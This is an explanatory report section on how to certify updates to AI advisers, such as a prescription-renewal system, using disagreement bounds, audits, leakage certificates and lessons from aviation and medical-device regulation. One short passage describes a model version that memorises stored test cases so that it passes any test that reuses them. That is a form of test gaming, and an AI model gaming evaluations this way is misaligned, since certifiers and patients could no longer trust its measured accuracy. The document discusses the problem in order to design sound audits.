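If each case has only one right answer, the same comparison also gives a minimum error rate for the new version. Whenever the versions disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. They disagree on 3% of cases and the old version is wrong on 1%, so the new version must be wrong on at least 2%. In this example, the update made the system worse, and the new error rate is between two and four times the old one.

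In practice, both rates are estimates. If the old version handled 1,000 cases without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. If the two versions then agree on all of 3,000 new cases, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is 0.1%. Each bound has 95% confidence, but either could be wrong, so the new version's error rate is at most 0.4% with 90% confidence. The 3,000 comparisons take only computer time, but the two bounds can be added only if the new cases come from the same kinds of patients as the old record.

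### Checking only the disagreements

When the bound is too loose, the certifier has to find the right answers, but only for cases where the versions disagree. In the earlier comparison of two advisers on 280 shared cases, exactly one adviser was right in 9% of cases. If the questions had all been yes-or-no, those would have been the only cases where the advisers disagreed, and the certifier would have needed the right answers to only about 25.

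Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds an audit on this idea:

1. Both versions process the same live requests.
2. The audit keeps a running upper bound on how often they disagree. If the bound falls below a tolerance set in advance, such as one percentage point, the audit approves the update without anyone checking an answer.
3. Otherwise, people find the right answers for a random sample of the disagreements. If the audit samples a quarter of them, each one counts four times.
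4. The audit keeps a running confidence interval for the difference between the error rates. It approves the update when the whole interval is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm when the whole interval is above zero.

Like Wald's test, the audit stays valid no matter how often the certifier checks the results. With the usual settings, it has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false verdict on an update.

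Balachandran tested the audit on 785 pairs of old and new models. Most were simple classifiers, but 70 pairs were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. In the main tests, the audit raised an alarm in 651 of 660 trials where the update had lowered accuracy by at least two percentage points, and in none of the 2,406 trials where the update had done no harm. At a tolerance of one point, the audit needed no right answers in 56% of the trials with acceptable updates. Where the versions disagreed more often, it needed a median of 327 right answers, compared with 2,906 for checking requests at random.

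The tests also showed why developers shouldn't rely on intuition about which updates are safe. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely made almost no difference, but another change meant to save computing power lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

The audit works only if people choose which disagreements to check without regard to how they turned out. If staff looked mainly at cases in which a patient had complained, the estimate would be biased. The mix of requests must also stay fairly stable. When Balachandran made the mix shift abruptly during the audit, the interval missed the true average difference in about 16% of trials instead of the permitted 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests reduced this to 6.5%.

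Versions are also harder to compare on medical advice than on forecasts. The same outcome can be used to score both versions' forecasts, but when the versions disagree about a renewal, the patient's outcome can follow from only one recommendation. The certifier would therefore often have to ask physicians which version was right, and the result would have the weaknesses of an agreement rate.

Small losses can also accumulate. Balachandran's method can limit the chance of any false verdict over any number of updates, but a correctly approved update can still be slightly worse than the version before it. With a tolerance of one point, ten correctly approved updates could lower accuracy by almost ten points. A certifier can prevent this by comparing every new version with the one that earned the original record, if the developer can still run that version.

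### Testing an adviser that never stops changing

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, also use a fixed point of comparison. They study AI systems that analyse data to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether two versions of a drug deliver their active ingredient in the same way. The most serious mistake is to declare the two versions equivalent when they aren't, and statisticians usually limit the chance of this to 5%. Changing the language model can push the error rate above that limit. In one example they cite, replacing one Claude model with another raised a system's false-positive rate on one benchmark from 8% to 78%.

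For each proposed update, the method freezes the new version and then simulates new studies in which the drugs are not equivalent. The studies cover a list of scenarios, such as different numbers of volunteers or more people dropping out. The method estimates how often the new version wrongly declares the drugs equivalent, sometimes using a standard analysis of the same data to make the estimate more precise. It approves the update only if the upper confidence bound on this false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise, the current version stays in use.

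If every bad update had the same small chance of passing, one would eventually get through. Sun and colleagues therefore make the test stricter with each update, so that the permitted chance of a mistake on update r is proportional to 1/r². That chance is 0.24% for the first update and 0.0024% for the tenth. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total for all future updates is at most 0.4%. They set aside another 0.1% for mistakes about the standard analysis.

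The chance of ever approving a version with a false-positive rate above 4.52% is therefore at most 0.5%. Even if such a version were always wrong, the overall chance of a false positive in a future study would be at most 4.52% + 0.5% × 95.48%, which is 5%.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Validation kept the drug analyst's false-positive rate at or below 4.5%, compared with as much as 9.8% without it. A less strict method, which tested every update on the same stored studies, let through a version with a rate above 5% in a fifth of the runs. Under the stricter method, the final versions had only 82% of the power to detect true equivalence that the best valid updates would have given. In a second experiment, on whether to launch new features in a shopping app, the figure was 96%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, helped fund the research.

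The method needs a great deal of computing but no human answers, because the people who simulate the data already know the truth. Its guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, so a certifier can use it only where good simulations exist. Statisticians can simulate a study of two drugs that differ, but nobody can simulate patients asking for advice nearly as well, as Bean's study of medical chatbots showed.

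A certifier could still borrow two of its ideas. The first is to write new test cases for each version after the developer has frozen it, instead of reusing old ones. The second is to encourage developers to put the most important rules outside the language model. Sun and colleagues show that if every possible route through an analysis ends in a fixed calculation, developers can test the routes together and then change the language model without retesting. Similarly, if ordinary program code blocked every renewal of a certain drug for patients whose records show they are pregnant, that protection would still work after the model changed.

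### Promising to change only one thing

Most useful updates are meant to change some answers. If a developer improves a system's advice on diabetes, the new version should answer some diabetes questions differently, and a limit on how much the two versions' answers can differ overall could block the improvement. Usama and Qadir instead ask whether an update changed anything it wasn't meant to.

Before training the new version, the developer states which kinds of questions the update will affect. It also publishes a code computed from this statement, so that any later change to the statement can be detected. After training, both versions answer ordinary questions outside the declared area. Every changed answer counts as "leakage", whether it is better or worse. An auditor can measure leakage without knowing the right answers, and certify the update if the rate is below a stated limit. For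 an update with no leakage, certifying a limit of 2% takes as few as 172 questions.

Usama and Qadir tested this on language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, mainly using multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. With ordinary training methods, most of the changes fell outside the declared area. The medical update described above changed 22% of answers to medical questions and 10% of the others. In another test, training the same model to file science and technology news under business also changed 22% of its answers on unrelated subjects, largely because the training examples had always listed the options in the same order and the model had learned to pick C more often.

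Training the new version to keep the old version's answers on a separate set of questions prevented most of the leakage. For the medical update, leakage fell from 9.9% to as little as 1.4%, low enough for a certificate with a 5% limit. The constraint also reduced the update's improvement in medical answers from 2.8 percentage points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

The certificates also add up across updates, since the total change outside all the declared areas can't exceed the sum of the leaks. After four ordinary updates, one model had changed 19% of its answers outside the declared areas and another had changed 41%. With the constraint, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

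A 5% limit on disagreement is far too loose for many advisers. If the old version was wrong in 1% of cases outside the declared area, the new one could be wrong in 6% of them and still meet the limit. Much tighter limits may be impossible at present, because even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answer. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with the questions grouped differently, tiny numerical differences altered 0.7% of one model's answers and almost 1% of another's. In open-ended conversation, regrouping changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update could earn a certificate.

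### New abilities, memorised cases and rare failures

All these methods depend on some overlap between what the old and new versions do. Suppose Doctronic tuned its system to approve half of the 28% of requests that the old version passed to a physician. The versions would disagree on at least 14% of requests, so the bound would be useless.

A certifier could handle a new version by dividing renewal requests according to which versions approve them. The old record can still support renewals that both versions approve. Renewals that only the new version approves should count as a new group, with its own period of supervision. If the new version can also do something different, such as read photographs of skin, the old record is no evidence of how well it does that.

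Testing the new version on the old version's cases can also be misleading because the developer may have used those cases, with their outcomes, to train the new version. It would then look better than it is, as with the forecasting backtests. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, a version that answers every stored case correctly and everything else incorrectly. Such a version would pass any test that reused the stored cases.

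Measuring disagreement largely avoids this problem. It doesn't require outcomes, so a certifier can use new requests, which can't have been in the training data. The certifier should still avoid the kinds of questions the developer used to train the new version to copy the old one. When Usama and Qadir trained a model this way on one group of subjects and tested it on another, leakage from one medical update was 5.5%, compared with 2.9% when the training included the tested subjects.

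Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. To carry over a claim that the system makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000, a certifier would want about 30,000 cases with no disagreement between the old and new versions. A computer can easily compare that many answers. But if a model gives a different answer 0.7% of the time when rerun on the same case, it would produce about 210 disagreements even if the developer had changed nothing, so the developer would first have to make the system's answers exactly reproducible.

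Checking the disagreements can still find rare failures much faster than checking cases at random. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error in 100 of 100,000 cases, the old version made none of those errors, and the two disagree on 1,000 cases. All 100 errors are among those 1,000 disagreements, while a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only one of them on average. Checking disagreements can't find dangerous errors that both versions make, so the certifier has to rely on the old record for a limit on how common those are.

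### Certifying the developer instead

If versions are replaced before they build up a long enough record, a certifier could certify the company that makes them. It would use the company's history of updates to predict whether the next one will be sound. In safety engineering, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2018: how much confidence to place in a new program when earlier programs from the same development process ran for a long time without failing. The US Food and Drug Administration has also tried a developer-based scheme for medical software.

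This assumes that the company will make the next version using a similar process, with similar methods, tests and staff, and that the update will be a similar kind of change to the earlier ones. Twenty small corrections without a problem are weak evidence that a switch to an entirely new language model will go well. The certifier would also need a full list of released versions, including any that the company quickly withdrew.

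A short run of sound updates is also weak evidence that the next one will be sound. A company whose 20 updates were all sound could still have up to a 14% chance of releasing a bad one next time, by the exact form of the rule of three. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 sound updates in a row, or roughly 40 years at one every seven weeks. And the certifier could count each update as sound only once there were enough outcomes to judge it.

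Certifying how the company handles updates is more practical. The company could agree to freeze each new version, compare it with the last certified one on recent requests, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of the disagreements. It would publish, for each group of patients, the cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and keep the old version available in case it had to switch back. This is closer to inspection than to a track record, and a good procedure can still miss a fault that nobody thought to measure, as happened with GPT-4o. But a minor update that passed the comparison could keep the old record within days, while a new language model would have to build its own under supervision.

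## How regulators credit machines for past service

Long before language models, aviation regulators had to decide how much a machine's record should count. For many years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally barred twin-engine airliners from flying more than an hour from a suitable airport. FAA's *Airworthiness standards* for the Boeing 777 attribute this limit to concerns about engine and aircraft reliability. In 1985, according to FAA (2003), the agency began to let airlines exceed the limit under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made the programme part of the regulations.

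### Engine hours and shutdown rates

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the requirements that aircraft designs must meet for flights far from an airport. For a design to qualify by service experience, the worldwide fleet with the same combination of airframe and engine must accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours, which would take thirty busy twin-engine aircraft about a year. The FAA then compares the fleet's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over 12 months, with a limit that depends on how far from an airport the aircraft may fly.

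| Longest diversion to an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

The danger is that both engines fail, which happens too rarely to measure directly. Suppose each engine fails once in 50,000 hours. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of the two fails is 16/50,000, or 0.032%. If the aircraft then flies three hours on the other engine, the chance that this one fails too is 3/50,000, or 0.006%. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 52 million flights. The FAA can therefore use a record of fairly common events to limit the risk of a very rare one, provided the engines fail independently.

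Regulators don't always credit machines for past service. In 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. ETOPS rules now generally stop airlines from doing the same work on both engines of a twin-engine jet during one maintenance visit. A certifier could estimate the chance that an AI system and the physician who reviews its advice would both err, but in Utah the physicians saw only the information the system had gathered, so some of their errors would coincide.

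The shutdown rate is also less precise than it looks. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would exactly meet the 180-minute limit, but the true rate could be as high as 0.042 per 1,000 hours, about twice the limit. The FAA also requires the manufacturer to list every shutdown and every occasion when an engine didn't deliver the desired thrust, with the circumstances and the cause. The manufacturer must then show that it has an effective correction for each cause, unless it can't find the cause, no correction is technically feasible, or the fleet's shutdown rate is already low enough. The corrections go into a document that specifies the approved configuration, maintenance and procedures, and the approval applies only to aircraft that conform to it.

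Even after an aircraft design is approved, each airline needs its own approval to fly the routes. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains how airlines get it. FAA rules then require the airline to keep monitoring its engines and to act if shutdowns reach specified rates. An AI certifier could likewise approve a system for a task and then separately approve each clinic that wants to use it.

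The FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the manufacturer offers compensating evidence, which can include experience with another aircraft. But the new aircraft's own experience must make up a significant part of the total. An AI certifier could do the same, giving a new version some credit for its predecessor's record but never letting it qualify on that record alone.

### Approval at entry into service

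Waiting for 250,000 hours of service is expensive for a manufacturer whose new aircraft is meant to cross oceans. For the Boeing 777, the FAA wrote special conditions that replaced the wait with design evidence and testing. The aircraft entered service in June 1995 with approval for 180-minute diversions. This route is called Early ETOPS in the current rules.

The manufacturer must show what it has done to prevent each relevant problem on its earlier aircraft from recurring on the new design. It designs the engine installation to meet the same shutdown rates, runs it in a validation test, and then takes it apart completely to look for damage. If the aircraft needs its auxiliary power unit (a small extra engine) for ETOPS, one must run through the equivalent of 3,000 flights. Test crews fly the longest permitted diversions on one engine, with other systems failing as well. After approval,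 the manufacturer must keep reporting problems to the FAA and proposing solutions.

A combined route requires most of this testing plus 15,000 engine-hours in service. Those hours are nearly useless for estimating the shutdown rate, because engines that shut down five times as often as the 180-minute limit allows would still have a 22% chance of completing them without a shutdown. But the hours in service can expose common faults in manufacturing or maintenance that test flights missed.

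Early ETOPS works because engineers understand fairly well how engines fail. They can find a worn bearing and explain what it would have done after another thousand flights. A developer can test a language model on far more cases, but can't take it apart to look for an error that is about to appear. Regulators should therefore give less weight to design evidence and more to service experience for an AI adviser than they do for an engine.

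### Credit for software's past use

Two standards let developers use a record of past service in place of some evidence about how they built the software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls this "product service history". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls it "proven in use".

| Demand | Product service history | Proven in use |
|---|---|---|
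| Unchanged configuration | Control of the configuration throughout the period, and analysis of whether any change makes earlier experience irrelevant | The same software and chips, with a long history of use |
| Similar environment | Past use relevant to the intended use | Conditions the same or sufficiently close, with analysis and tests to cover any difference |
| Complete error reporting | Effective problem reporting, and the actual error rates | Adequate collection of failure data |

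In *Software Service History Handbook*, written for the FAA, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) call the idea of crediting software for past service simple in theory but "extremely problematic" in practice. In *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) drew up flow charts for deciding whether a service history qualifies, and found that most paths ended in discarding it. They thought service history was usable only for software whose failure would have minor effects.

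A hosted language model, which runs on its provider's computers, usually fails the requirement for an unchanged configuration, since the provider can change the set-up without notice, even while the model keeps the same dated name. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, say that a component must usually count as a different component after a bug fix. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that this conflicts with improving a system by retraining it. A clinic could comply by running a frozen copy of an open model on its own computers, but it would have to give up improvements for as long as it wanted to keep the record.

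Whether two environments are similar enough is harder to judge. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) shows this with an imaginary temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The maker fits new chips, which execute every instruction as the old ones did, and sells the sensor to a plant that reaches extreme temperatures every day. Earlier customers' plants rarely got so hot, and when they did, they shut down, which also restarted the software. An assessor judges the two environments "sufficiently similar" because both are within the sensor's specification. In the new plant, however, the chips send more error signals and the software keeps running, so the memory for logging errors overflows and the sensor fails about every two weeks.

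The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband say that engineers cut back on testing because they considered the unit proven in use. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, which made a number too large for the software to convert, and the first flight failed in June 1996.

The environment can also change because users get better at their jobs. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. One fault appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machines had given 50,000 treatments before the first known accident. A language model's users can change their behavior much more than the Therac-25's operators did. Patients learn which answers get a prescription renewed, and doctors who come to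 trust the system may stop adding details it once needed. A fixed form with a few questions would make past and future requests easier to compare than open conversation does.

Ladkin says the statistics require every failure to be detected. In his example, the logger failed, and nobody had asked whether it would record its own failure. A hosted model's log can hold every answer, but it doesn't show which answers were wrong unless someone follows up with the patients.

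An AI adviser can easily meet the requirement for volume of use. IEC 61508's lowest safety level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and to qualify, a developer needs about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. (Ladkin gives the confidence level as 90%, but by the rule of three it is 95%.) The next level needs 3 million hours. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reports that most people in the field think it implausible that companies will have good enough data even for that second level. A popular chatbot could handle 3 million requests in days, although people might have checked the outcomes of only a few.

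Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler scheme that sets a minimum service period for each level of risk, though it isn't FAA policy. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the minimum is a million flight-hours. A million hours without a failure would put an upper bound of about 3 per million hours on the failure rate. Aircraft designers normally aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The bound is about 3,000 times higher than that target, so the scheme also relies on knowledge of the system's design.

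### When an approved aircraft changes

Manufacturers improve aircraft for decades without seeking a completely new approval each time. Under the American changed-product rule, a modified aircraft must in principle meet the latest safety requirements. The manufacturer can use older ones if the change isn't significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the latest ones would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.

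The FAA approved the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the 737's original certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail surface each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS took readings from only one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

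The earlier 737s had one of the longest service records in aviation, but none of that service involved MCAS. As a new system, MCAS still had to be reviewed against current requirements under the changed-product rule. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that reported in 2019, found that Boeing and the FAA had not evaluated it as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction as a familiar problem and apply the usual procedure.

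An update to an AI adviser can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer adds a tool to the renewal system that reads laboratory results and can overrule its recommendation. The language model and the drug list stay the same, but the tool might misread one laboratory's units and block hundreds of safe renewals, and physicians used to the old system might not know why. Whenever a new part can override an old one, a certifier should test the whole system again rather than keep the old record and test only the new part.

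### Approving updates in advance

The FDA can authorise updates to medical software in advance. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

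For the renewal system, a plan might allow retraining on new records each quarter. Each new version would have to match the approved one on every group of patients, as judged by the statistical comparisons described earlier, and the manufacturer would have to abandon any version that failed. The plan would not cover adding injectable drugs. The law also helps prevent small losses from accumulating across products. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market, it must use the version of the older device from before any changes under the plan.

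The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count. However, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers do the assessment themselves, so no independent body would check whether the planned changes were sensible.

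These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Neither scheme gives an updated system credit just because it has worked well. Advance approval requires the developer to say what will change and how it will test the result. This suits routine retraining, but a developer switching to a new language model often can't list everything that will change.

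### Judging the developer instead of the product

The FDA also tried to judge companies directly through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, launched in 2017 for makers of medical software. A company that showed "a robust culture of quality and organizational excellence" and agreed to monitor its products in use would get a lighter review of each new product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, and FDA staff spent two days at each, according to RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health*.

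The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency ended the pilot without adopting the scheme. US law requires special permission before an agency collects identical information from ten or more parties, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. It could formally apply the approach only to devices seeking approval as a new type, and few qualified. If it had approved one under special pilot conditions, those conditions would have applied to every equivalent device, including those from companies it had never appraised. It also couldn't demand more information than existing law required, and though the companies volunteered a good deal, it came in forms that were hard to compare.

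The FDA concluded that the precertification scheme was impractical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress.

The FDA faced real legal obstacles, but new powers wouldn't show whether the idea works. To find out, the agency would have to appraise many companies, follow their products for years and see whether the companies with better appraisals had fewer failures. The pilot's nine companies, with few eligible devices, couldn't provide that evidence. Companies also change, as software does. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, one of the nine, in January 2021, while the pilot was still running.

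In the pilot, FDA staff retested old applications using appraisals in place of some of the usual documents, and found that brief summaries of the appraisals raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed, with no further review expected, or the full report. Similarly, a doctor relying on a certificate needs the plain statement, while a certifier deciding whether to accept another body's work needs the full report.

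Under the 2025 text of California's SB 813, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Each organisation would have to explain how long its certificates last, which updates require a new one and how developers must report incidents. The text doesn't require a scored record of past advice. Incident reports would give past service some role in certification but, like complaints against doctors, they wouldn't give a certifier an error rate.
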